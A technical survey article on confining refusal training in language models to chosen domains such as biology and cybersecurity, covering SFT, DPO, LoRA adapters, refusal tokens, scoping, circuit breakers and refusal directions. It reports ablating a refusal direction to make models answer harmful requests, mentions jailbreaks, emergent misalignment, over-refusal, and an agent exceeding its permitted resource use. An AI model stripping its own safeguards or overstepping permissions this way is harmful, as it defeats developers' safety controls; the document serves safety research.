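# Confining safety fine-tuning and refusal to particular domains of a language model

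## What refusal training does and four ways to confine it

After pretraining, a large language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may well answer a request for help with a poison. Developers of chat assistants therefore use safety fine-tuning, which trains the model further to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Refusals are the result users notice most. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) defines a refusal as any case where a model declines or fails to carry out an instruction fully. It separates requests a model should not fulfil, which are the concern of safety fine-tuning, from requests it cannot fulfil, such as questions with no answer.

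Most developers apply refusal training to all subjects and all of the model's weights together, which makes it global safety training. Confinement limits the training, or the refusals it produces, to chosen domains (subject areas such as biology or cybersecurity), to parts of the network, or to certain conditions while the model runs.

The two-domain assistant is a hypothetical general assistant that a company offers to the public. The company wants it to refuse dangerous biology, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, and offensive cyber work, such as writing ransomware. It should answer nearly everything else, including biology homework, questions about vaccine storage and requests to find the bug in a firewall script.

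### How a chat model comes to refuse

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts, attach to each the answer they want, and adjust the model until it gives those answers a higher probability. Refusals are just some of the answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the quantity that training minimises as

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_{\theta}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

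Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the target answer, and $\pi_\theta$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the next token (a word or piece of a word). The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ mixes ordinary prompts and answers with toxic prompts and refusals. The formula doesn't label prompts by domain, such as biology, so the model can learn where to refuse only from the examples.

Refusal training needs few examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the training pairs, which was often enough for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) used 256 safety examples alongside 1,024 ordinary ones. The refusals were of the usual kind, a stock apology followed by a reason. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, complied with only 2% of the harmful prompts in each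 of two test sets. But it also answered only 39% and 41% of the prompts in two sets of harmless questions worded like harmful ones. For example, it refused to explain how to blow up a balloon as well as how to blow up a house.

When Kim and Kim deleted the apology from the training answers and kept the reason, compliance rose to 71% and 60% on the harmless sets and was 2% and 6% on the harmful sets. They attribute this to the model tying the stock phrase to alarming words in the prompt instead of to the prompt's meaning. Developers can also weight harmful and harmless examples differently. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) multiplies the loss on harmful prompts by $\alpha$ and the loss on harmless ones by $1-\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ makes the model safer but may make it less useful. In that form, the same $\alpha$ applies to every subject.

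After SFT, the model is trained on preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method, known as RLHF. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning then shifts the main model toward high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

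For the two-domain assistant, a preference pair might begin with a prompt asking how to alter a flu virus to spread more easily between mammals. The preferred answer declines and offers to explain how health agencies track flu strains, while the rejected answer starts listing laboratory steps.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, which learns from such pairs without reinforcement learning. Each answer $y$ gets a score for how much more likely it has become since training began:

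$$s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\theta}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss compares the score of the preferred answer, $y_c$, with that of the rejected one, $y_r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_c) - s(y_r)]\big)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers and falls as that gap widens. Lambert notes that the probabilities of both answers often drop, with the rejected one dropping further, and that some researchers think the lost probability shifts to behaviour the training data never covered. DPO also seems to need SFT first. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) report in *Refusal Tokens* that they did not get the refusal behaviour they wanted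 without it.

### The parts of the network

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector running through the stack as the residual stream. Each part takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. As *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts it in symbols,

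$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{MHA} + \Delta_{\ell}^{FFN}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of attention and feed-forward. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

Weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular prompt, and the residual stream consists of activations. Developers can change the model's behaviour by changing either. The residual stream is a running sum, so a vector added at one layer carries forward to later layers unless something cancels it. This is why researchers can speak of a refusal direction, a direction in activation space whose strength correlates with whether the model refuses.

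To change weights cheaply, developers often use a LoRA adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trained only a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size found in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter for it holds 24,576. Developers can merge the product $BA$ into the weights, subtract it again, or swap in another adapter. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) treats refusal training kept in an adapter as a plug-in safety patch. But adapters trained for unrelated tasks can weaken refusals, as *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) points out.

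### Three measures

The refusal rate is the share of prompts in a set that the model refuses, and it should be high on harmful prompts. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers harmfully, and it should be low. These prompts are often rewritten as jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to get past the safeguards. The two rates don't have to add up to 100%, because a model can respond to a harmful prompt with something vague and harmless.

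Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, define the over-refusal rate as the share of harmless test prompts that a model refuses, directly or indirectly. They tested models that answer from retrieved documents, some of which contained harmful text. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%.

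An average like that hides differences between subjects. In the same tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused chemical requests most often, then medical and legal ones, while cybersecurity requests were among those refused least often. So a model's refusal policy can vary by domain even if its developers never intended it to. For the two-domain assistant, the useful figures are the refusal and attack success rates within biology and cyber, and the over-refusal rates on harmless questions in those domains and on questions outside them.

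All three measures depend on a judge, usually another language model, to decide what counts as a refusal. Jain and colleagues checked their judge against 150 hand-labelled responses and found about 91% agreement. Of the 13 errors, 12 were qualified answers that the judge counted as answers but the rubric counted as refusals. Kim and Kim do not count a partial or overcautious reply as compliance. Small differences between papers' rates may therefore come from the marking scheme.

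### Why confine refusal, and why most developers do not

The oldest complaint about refusal training is over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. Lambert recalls an early chat model that wouldn't explain how to kill a Linux process because it was wrong to harm processes "or any other living being". Such refusals have become less prominent, and Lambert says the industry has moved to a narrower set of harms. But Kim and Kim's balloon example shows how easily training on a plain refusal dataset brings the problem back.

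Dual-use requests are harder because their answers can serve both legitimate work and harm, and the wording does not settle which is meant. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts asking for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics. The model answered one in full and refused the other because it sounded more like wrongdoing. If a model can only comply fully or refuse, policy writers for biology must either block all virology requests or risk letting dangerous detail through.

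OpenAI responded by changing the reward instead of confining it. For GPT-5, the reinforcement learning stage multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so that a high-level answer could earn reward where a detailed one earned none. In a controlled comparison on prompts from ChatGPT traffic, this improved safety on dual-use prompts and kept it about level on malicious ones. OpenAI's training also gives each safety category its own written specification, so global training can still apply different policies to different subjects. This weakens the case for confinement but does not eliminate it.

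A hospital, a security firm and a school would want different limits on what a model answers about biology and cybersecurity. Jain and colleagues describe the default way to serve such different customers, which is to train several models with different proportions of refusals from each category and keep retraining until the refusal rates are right. This becomes very expensive when there are many categories.

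Developers still use global training partly because it is convenient. Harmful requests span many subjects, and so do the public safety datasets. BeaverTails, which *Every Sample Counts* (2026) used for safety tuning, has 330,000 labelled prompt-response pairs in 14 categories. A developer who trains on all of it does not have to guess which categories will matter later.

The other reason is that preference training in one domain also changes behaviour in others. Lambert reports that RLHF generalises across domains far better than SFT, and cites a navigation experiment in which models trained with compass directions were tested with left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the unfamiliar version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%. The experiment did not test refusal, so it is only suggestive here. Broad generalisation is useful when developers can't list every harmful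 request in advance, but it is unwanted in the two-domain assistant. There it causes spillover, which is a change in refusal in one domain caused by training or editing aimed at another.

### Four things "confined" can mean

A developer can confine refusal to particular subjects through the choice of training data. For the two-domain assistant, the developer pairs dangerous biology and offensive cyber prompts with refusals, and all other prompts, including harmless ones that resemble the dangerous ones, with ordinary answers. This training may still change every weight in the model.

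Confinement by place in the network restricts which weights may change, for instance to the middle layers or to a LoRA adapter.

Another option is for the model, or code attached to it, to estimate while the model runs whether a request belongs to a restricted domain, and to turn on refusal only if it does. Jain and colleagues do this with marker tokens, one per category of refusal. The developer can compare each token's predicted probability with a threshold.

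Finally, the developer can leave the model's refusal behavior unchanged and add a separate filter, usually a safety classifier that flags exchanges about the restricted domains.

People easily run the first two together, since a small change to the weights sounds like a narrow change in behaviour. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, provide the clearest evidence that it need not be. They trained three reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on harmful requests paired with refusals. Rank-1 adapters in the MLP layers alone made the models about as safe as retraining every weight did, and cost much less reasoning ability. Updating 16 middle layers was often enough. Yet the safety gains showed up on StrongREJECT, a set of 310 policy-violating questions, and across the 14 harm categories of BeaverTails. The weight change was about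 as confined as LoRA allows, and the refusals covered every kind of harm in the tests. (Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test jailbreaks, and the advantage over full retraining disappeared when they started from an ordinary instruction-following model.)

This is unsurprising given the arithmetic of a rank-1 adapter. $A$ is a single row, so for any input $x$ the product $Ax$ is one number, and the adapter adds that number times the fixed vector $B$ to the layer's output. Every prompt passes through the adapter, whatever its subject. The examples used to train $A$ determine whether $Ax$ is large only for dangerous biology or for anything that sounds dangerous. If the company behind the two-domain assistant trains a tiny adapter on a general refusal dataset, it should expect the assistant to refuse dangerous-sounding requests on any subject.

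Narrow training data can also have broad effects. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), researchers trained models in sequence to refuse harmful requests and questions beyond their knowledge. When safety training came first, the models refused harmful requests at a high rate but lost general ability and got more factual questions wrong. The reverse order avoided this. The researchers suspect that safety-refusal training can broadly suppress answering when knowledge-refusal training follows it. Because these losses depended on the order, they are hard to attribute to the safety data alone, but that data was not intended to make the models worse at factual questions.

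## Training a model to refuse only in chosen domains

To train the two-domain assistant, a developer first labels every prompt with its domain and whether the assistant should answer it. A request to write ransomware gets the labels "cyber" and "refuse", while a request for help recovering files after a ransomware attack gets "cyber" and "answer". Researchers call harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones contrast data. The developer includes them deliberately, because without them nothing in the training set would distinguish a request to carry out an attack from a question about attacks.

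The developer then mixes the labelled examples into a general chat dataset and runs SFT as usual. Afterwards, the developer measures refusal rates separately for harmful and harmless prompts, both inside and outside the chosen domains. Comparing each rate with the rate before training shows the effect of the training, and any change outside the chosen domains is spillover.

Jain and colleagues tested how much it matters to include look-alikes, which are answerable questions that resemble the refused ones. They trained Llama-3-8B to refuse only questions about events after its training data ended or facts that depend on today's date. After training on about 2,000 such refusals and no look-alikes, the model also refused about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from roughly none. Its refusal rate on questions that a model should decline for other reasons rose from about 40% to 50%. As few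 as 200 refusals raised both rates. Neither rate rose when the researchers added one look-alike per refusal, in this case a question about a dated event from before the cutoff.

Look-alikes help less when the training data contains fewer of them. CoCoNot, the larger dataset that Jain and colleagues used for their main experiments, has only one look-alike for every ten refusals. A model trained on the refusals without the look-alikes refused 31.8% of the harmless look-alikes in the test set, and a model trained on both refused 18.2%. A model trained with no refusal data refused only 1.3% of them, but it also refused only 55% of the unsafe requests.

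### Refusal tokens

Jain and colleagues add labels to the training answers in the form of refusal tokens. Before training, they put a category token in front of each refusal and a respond token in front of every other answer. The model learns to produce the token first and then an answer that fits it. At run time, the developer can read the probability of each token before the model writes its answer, and can override the choice.

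CoCoNot has five categories of requests, and only one of them, safety, is about harm. "Humanizing" requests treat the model as a person, for example by asking for its opinions. "Indeterminate" questions have no settled answer, "incomplete" ones lack information or rest on a false premise, and "unsupported" ones need an ability the model doesn't have.

The developer picks the categories to adjust and a threshold $T$. If the most probable refusal token belongs to one of those categories and has a probability above $T$, the model emits that token and refuses. Otherwise it emits the most probable marker.

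Suppose the two-domain assistant had a biology token and a cyber token, and a user asked how to grow a bacterial culture at home. The model might give the biology token a probability of 0.22, the cyber token 0.03 and the respond token 0.75. With no threshold, the assistant answers. With a biology threshold of 0.1, it refuses because 0.22 is higher, and with a threshold of 0.3, it answers again. For a question about port scanners, the probabilities might be 0.01, 0.15 and 0.84. The assistant answers this question in all three cases because the developer has set no threshold for cyber.

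This rule can only add refusals. If the biology token had a probability of 0.60, it would be the most probable marker and the model would refuse at any threshold. To make the model refuse less often in a category, the developer has to suppress that category's token or lower its score directly.

Jain and colleagues set a threshold of 0.1 for the two categories with the lowest refusal rates. The table compares the result with the same model without this change and with another model that used a single refusal token for all categories.

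| Share refused | Humanizing | Indeterminate | Incomplete | Unsupported | Safety | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category tokens, no threshold | 85.2% | 85.6% | 88.8% | 85.4% | 99.2% | 11.6% |
| Threshold of 0.1 for humanizing and indeterminate | 90.1% | 93.6% | 90.1% | 89.2% | 98.7% | 11.9% |
| Single token, threshold of 0.1 | 93.8% | 88.5% | 95.0% | 94.8% | 100% | 22.8% |

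Changing the thresholds for the two chosen categories raised refusal in them by 5 and 8 percentage points and barely affected refusal of harmless look-alikes, whereas changing the single-token model's threshold raised its refusal of those look-alikes from 13.3% to 22.8%. Refusal of unsupported requests also rose by almost 4 points, although that category's threshold had not changed. The researchers chose the thresholds using the test questions, so the gains are probably slightly overstated.

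Suppressing one token at a time worked for four of the five categories, with little effect on the others. The exception was humanizing requests, many of which resemble requests in other categories, so the model refused them under a different token. For example, it could refuse a request for stock tips as unsafe or because it lacks real-time data. If biology and cyber each had a token, the two categories would overlap less, but a request to hack a DNA synthesiser would fall under both.

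The tokens also don't fully control refusal, so a developer who wants the model to answer in a domain can't rely on them alone. In a test with one refusal token, the model refused in 46 of the 323 cases where it had produced the respond token. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, turning off the category tokens cut refusals of unsafe prompts only from 88.5% to 72.5%.

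Jain and colleagues did not split safety into subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, which is the main gap in their work for confining refusal by subject. The safety category was already at 99%, so there was almost no room for a threshold to raise it. They also did not test jailbreaks.

### Listing what the model may answer

A bank that runs a customer-service bot would rather list what the bot may answer and have it refuse everything else. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) calls this scoping and compares six ways of doing it on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the allowed domains were types of task, such as summarising or judging the tone of a review, so the results apply to subjects like biology only by analogy.

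- A system prompt tells the model to answer only requests of the allowed kind.
- SFT trains the model on ordinary answers to allowed requests and on "I cannot answer that" for the others.
- DPO uses the same two answers as a preference pair, with the refusal preferred only for requests outside the scope.
- A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations of the unchanged model and decides whether to let the request through.
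- Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues devised in 2024 for dangerous requests, change the model's activations on requests outside the scope.
- The last method runs SFT and then circuit breakers.

Circuit breakers need more explanation. Let $h(x)$ be the activations at certain layers before training and $h'(x)$ the activations after it. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{accept} = \lVert h(x) - h'(x) \rVert^2 \qquad \mathcal{L}_{reject} = \max\{0, \cos(h(x), h'(x))\}$$

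Training keeps the model's activations where they were on allowed requests. On all other requests, it turns the activations until they are at right angles to the originals, so the model can no longer write a sensible answer. One model trained this way, when asked for a letter to its younger self, repeated "words words TV" and then just "TV". The researchers counted such output as a rejection, but a business such as a bank would probably want to show users a polite refusal instead.

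The hardest test used out-of-distribution requests, meaning kinds of request absent from both the allowed and the rejected training examples. Yunis and colleagues ran it twice on Mistral-7B, allowing six language tasks in one run and maths and programming in the other. A good method refuses few allowed requests and nearly all out-of-distribution ones.

| Method | Language tasks: allowed requests refused | Language tasks: unseen requests refused | Maths and programming: allowed requests refused | Maths and programming: unseen requests refused |
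|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| SFT | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| DPO | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| SFT, then circuit breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

Every method except the system prompt refused at least 95% of requests of the kinds used in its training, so testing only on those kinds would have shown little difference between these methods. On unseen requests, circuit breakers and the probe performed best. But the probe blocked 19% of the allowed language tasks, and the model with circuit breakers did no better on those tasks than the untrained model, while SFT nearly doubled the score. Results also varied a lot between tasks, which the averages don't show.

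SFT did badly here largely because the rejected examples were so similar. When the language tasks were allowed, all the rejected examples came from program execution and maths problems. SFT did much better with more varied rejections, and Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with SFT or a probe unless varied examples are hard to get. Circuit breakers are difficult to tune, and a small change in the number of training steps can change their results a lot.

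*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the study, also tests seven kinds of jailbreak on the scoped models. The probe and the two methods with circuit breakers resisted best, SFT and the system prompt did poorly, and no method came close to stopping every attack. In another experiment, the model had to accept a single summarising task and reject all other tasks. Every trained method managed this when the training examples of what to reject included other summarising tasks. When they didn't, only the probe and the methods with circuit breakers still did well. Near neighbours therefore matter here as well, this time as examples of what to refuse.

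A model with a list of allowed topics should refuse a request nobody anticipated, while a model with a list of forbidden topics should answer it. SFT's 28% refusal rate on unseen requests is therefore far too low for the bank's bot, but it would make the two-domain assistant unusable because most unseen requests to that assistant are harmless. This is why a list of allowed topics doesn't suit a general assistant. Such a list doesn't replace safety training either, since a tutor restricted to biology will still receive requests about making pathogens more dangerous.

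### Does refusal spread to harms left out of training?

Refusal can also spread to harmful requests that the training set didn't cover, which a developer may welcome. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, tested this with jailbreaks that ask for hate speech against 16 minority groups, whom current models protect unevenly. They used DPO to train a LoRA adapter on a Llama model with 1 billion weights. In each training pair, the preferred answer was a refusal by Google's Gemini, and the rejected answer was the Llama model's own harmful response.

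One run excluded every prompt about Native Americans from training, and the model was then tested on about 2,000 of them. The defence rate, the share of attacks the model withstood, rose from 0.32 to 0.73. Another run excluded the one of four attack types that the model had resisted least. The defence rate against that type rose from 0.06 to 0.39, though the model still failed on 61% of those attacks.

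The test had no harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would have scored a perfect 1. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the model learned to recognise hate speech in general or just to refuse more often. The trivia result from Jain and colleagues is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. The left-out prompts also came from the same generator as the training prompts, which makes transfer easier.

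Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, measured both sides, though for a different behaviour: whether an AI agent stays within the permissions it has. The agent, a model with 4 billion weights, does a job using resources such as calls to an outside service, and the instructions limit how many it may use. Reinforcement learning maximises

$$R_{task} - \lambda I$$

where $R_{task}$ rewards useful work, $I$ is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ was 1. Under a tight limit, the trained agent broke the rules in 8.3% of attempts. The figure was 27.1% before training, and 75.0% for an agent trained on $R_{task}$ alone. Under a looser limit, the trained agent lawfully used the extra allowance in 93.8% of attempts, up from 68.8% before training.

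So the agent had not just become more cautious in general. It also broke the rules less when Shen reworded the limits, and when each account had its own limit instead of the single overall one used in training. The reward for useful work probably matters here, because an agent that holds back when it has permission to act earns less reward. This discourages needless caution, much as look-alike prompts do in refusal training.

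Other evidence suggests that models don't reliably follow rules that their fine-tuning examples never demonstrate. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on many documents about a charter with seven rules for dispatching trading ships. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of five of the rules, and the models followed those five almost perfectly. In cases that depended on the other two, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version that wasn't trained on the documents. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%.

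The same researchers fine-tuned a charter-trained model on examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After they replaced just 2% of the examples with ones that favoured profit, this fell to 13%. The other 98% fitted both motives, so the few contrary examples determined which one the model followed. A refusal dataset can be ambiguous in the same way if every biology prompt in it is dangerous. The model could be refusing because of the biology or because of the danger, and a handful of mislabelled examples may determine which.

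Hate speech against another group closely resembles the training examples in Brito's experiment, while the two missing charter rules covered different content. Refusal seems to transfer fairly well to similar harms, but much less to rules that the training examples don't demonstrate. None of these experiments tested transfer from one domain to another, such as from biology to cybersecurity.

### Why training tends to find a general solution

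A toy model shows why narrow refusal is harder to learn. Suppose the model gives each request a score

$$s = w_d d + w_b b + c$$

where $d$ is 1 if the request is dangerous, $b$ is 1 if it is about biology, and both are otherwise 0. A score of 1 means a firm refusal, a score of 0 or less means an answer, and anything in between leans toward refusal. Suppose also that training finds the smallest numbers that fit the examples, with size measured as $w_d^2 + w_b^2 + c^2$.

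| Training examples | $w_d$, $w_b$, $c$ | Size | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous biology | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | Leans toward refusing everything |
| Also answer harmless biology | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | Refuses danger in every subject |
| Also answer dangerous requests in other subjects | 1, 1, −1 | 3 | Refuses only dangerous biology |

When the toy model is trained only on refusals, even a harmless question about cooking gets a refusal score of 1/3. Adding harmless biology examples removes this over-refusal, but the smallest change that fits the training data then makes the model refuse dangerous requests on any subject. Limiting refusal strictly to dangerous biology requires the largest change, as well as training examples in which the model answers dangerous requests on other subjects, which few developers would want to write. Real networks have far more than the toy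 model's two features, and the toy model doesn't predict one result of the trivia experiment, in which look-alikes also stopped the rise in other kinds of refusal.

The best evidence that real training behaves like this comes from harmful fine-tuning. A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security holes, can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it in models with as few as half a billion weights, and with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. According to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), Soligo and colleagues proposed in 2026 that this happens because becoming harmful in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming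 harmful in one domain, and the result is more stable.

In one limited search, changing the training schedule did not clearly produce the narrow solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied how the learning rate rises and falls during training and found no strong case in which a model fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better behaved elsewhere. The search covered 29 schedules, all on one model and one domain, according to the paper's workshop version. They also found that a model's activations on test prompts before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. If the same holds for refusal, a developer could forecast before training which subjects are at risk of spillover.

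That condition may not hold, because these experiments made models more harmful, and adding refusals is a different change. The argument about size should apply to both, but none of these studies compared the size of a narrow refusal update with that of a general one.

### Penalties that keep the change narrow

If training drifts toward general solutions, the developer can try to make the drift expensive. The simplest way is to add a penalty for departing from the original model:

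$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(\theta) + \lambda_{KL}\, D_{KL}(\theta, \theta_0)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the ordinary training loss, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the new model's predictions have moved from those of the original model $\theta_0$. Kaczér and colleagues found that this penalty largely prevented emergent misalignment, but it also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour and interfered with a harmless arithmetic task that required new responses. Because they computed the penalty on the training examples, it discouraged the intended change along with the unintended one. They also cite Soligo and colleagues' finding that the misalignment spreads once training continues briefly without the penalty.

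Mixing ordinary data into the training set worked better in the researchers' comparison, provided they chose the data well. They looked for answers that deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability to than the aligned model did. Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals, and including them made the model give more incoherent answers to general questions, so the researchers filtered them out. With that filter, this was the best method overall, and it left the narrow behaviour intact.

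Researchers still disagree about whether mixing in harmless data reliably stops misalignment from spreading. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement to the standard test, whose results change substantially with longer prompts. Developers measuring the spillover of refusal should probably vary the length of their test prompts too.

A more direct approach for refusal is to apply the penalty only where the model shouldn't change. The method in *Every Sample Counts* comes close to this. It keeps the model near a helpful reference model on harmless prompts and adds two conditions:

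$$\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_u) \geq \varepsilon_U \qquad \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_h) \leq \varepsilon_H$$

The probability of a refusal $y_r$ must be above a floor for an unsafe prompt $x_u$ and below a cap for a harmless prompt $x_h$. Earlier methods apply such limits on average, so a model could meet the cap while refusing nearly every question about, say, vaccine storage. This method applies them to each training prompt separately. Each prompt has a weight that grows while the model violates its limit, and the developer can allow small violations with a penalty so that a few unusual examples don't worsen results on the rest. In tests on small models, the method reduced the worst violations and largely preserved performance.

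The published version uses one floor and one cap for all subjects. A developer could instead set a high floor for dangerous biology and offensive cyber work and apply the cap everywhere else. But training enforces these limits only on the training prompts, so the developer would still need to test how the model responds to new ones.

### When spillover helps

Whether spillover helps or hurts depends mostly on what people ask outside the chosen domains. Suppose the two-domain assistant receives a million such requests a day, and 1,000 of them are harmful. If training raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points for all of them, the assistant refuses 100 more harmful requests and 99,900 more harmless ones. Only preventing very severe harms could justify refusing that many harmless requests. The bank's bot should decline nearly every request outside its allowed list, so the same spillover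 is a benefit there.

Spillover is also welcome in a general assistant when it reaches only harmful requests, as in the second row of the toy model. An assistant trained on biology and cyber that also starts to refuse help with fraud has gained some protection for free, unless its owner has a reason to answer those requests. (Training that removes refusals can spread in the same way, and there the free extra is a loss of protection.)

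A developer needs the two outside test sets from the start of the procedure to tell these cases apart. If refusals rise only on the harmful set, most developers can leave the model as it is. If they also rise on the harmless set, the model is over-refusing. The best-supported remedy is to add more look-alikes, closer to one for every refusal than one for every ten.

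## Finding where refusal sits in the network

To confine refusal to one part of a network, a developer first has to find the part that produces it. Researchers have looked in the activations, which change with every prompt, and in the fixed weights. Studies of activations mostly suggest a shared mechanism with some variation. Researchers studying weights have not agreed on a location much more specific than the middle of the network.

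### The single refusal direction

Much of this work builds on a result from 2024. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer $l$, and at each formatting token $i$ that follows the user's instruction, they averaged the residual stream over each set and subtracted one average from the other:

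$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{harm}|}\sum_{t \in D_{harm}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{safe}|}\sum_{t \in D_{safe}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the residual stream for prompt $t$. If the stream had only two numbers, and they averaged (5, 2) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones, the difference would be (4, 0). The second number becomes zero because its average is the same for both sets.

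The formula gives one candidate vector for every layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on another 32 prompts of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

Adding this vector to the residual stream made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests. On 159 such requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, Qwen 72B's attack success rate rose from 8.5% to 78%. After the same change, Llama-2 70B's rate was only 4.4% with its default system prompt, but 62.9% without it.

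The harmful prompts came from four benchmarks and covered many kinds of harm. Averaging over them preserves what these kinds have in common but obscures their differences. The experiment therefore showed that a shared component exists and has a large effect on refusal, but it could not have found separate components for biology and cybersecurity. Later researchers computed a direction for each kind of refusal and compared the directions.

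### Eleven directions with much the same effect

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed 11 directions, each from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones. Some directions covered kinds of harm, such as hate speech and help with crime, and others covered the non-safety categories of CoCoNot, such as requests that treat the model as a person or lack information.

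The table gives the cosine similarity between some of these directions in Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. A value of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.

| | Crime | Hate speech | Inappropriate topics | Professional advice | Humanizing | Incomplete | Indeterminate | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 1 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
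| Hate speech | 0.92 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.81 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Professional advice | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The refusal directions for the four harm categories are more similar to each other (0.73 to 0.92) than to the directions for other kinds of refusal (0.33 to 0.67). Sampling variation is too small to explain the remaining differences among the four. When Joad and colleagues recomputed a harm category's direction from separate samples of prompts, the versions had an average similarity of about 0.98 or 0.99.

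The cosines in the table are probably too high, because all eight directions use the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose two categories have average activations of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, and the harmless prompts average (−1, −1). Subtracting the harmless average gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose cosine is 0.8. But the shared pool doesn't easily explain why the harm categories are closer to each other than to the rest, since it affects both comparisons.

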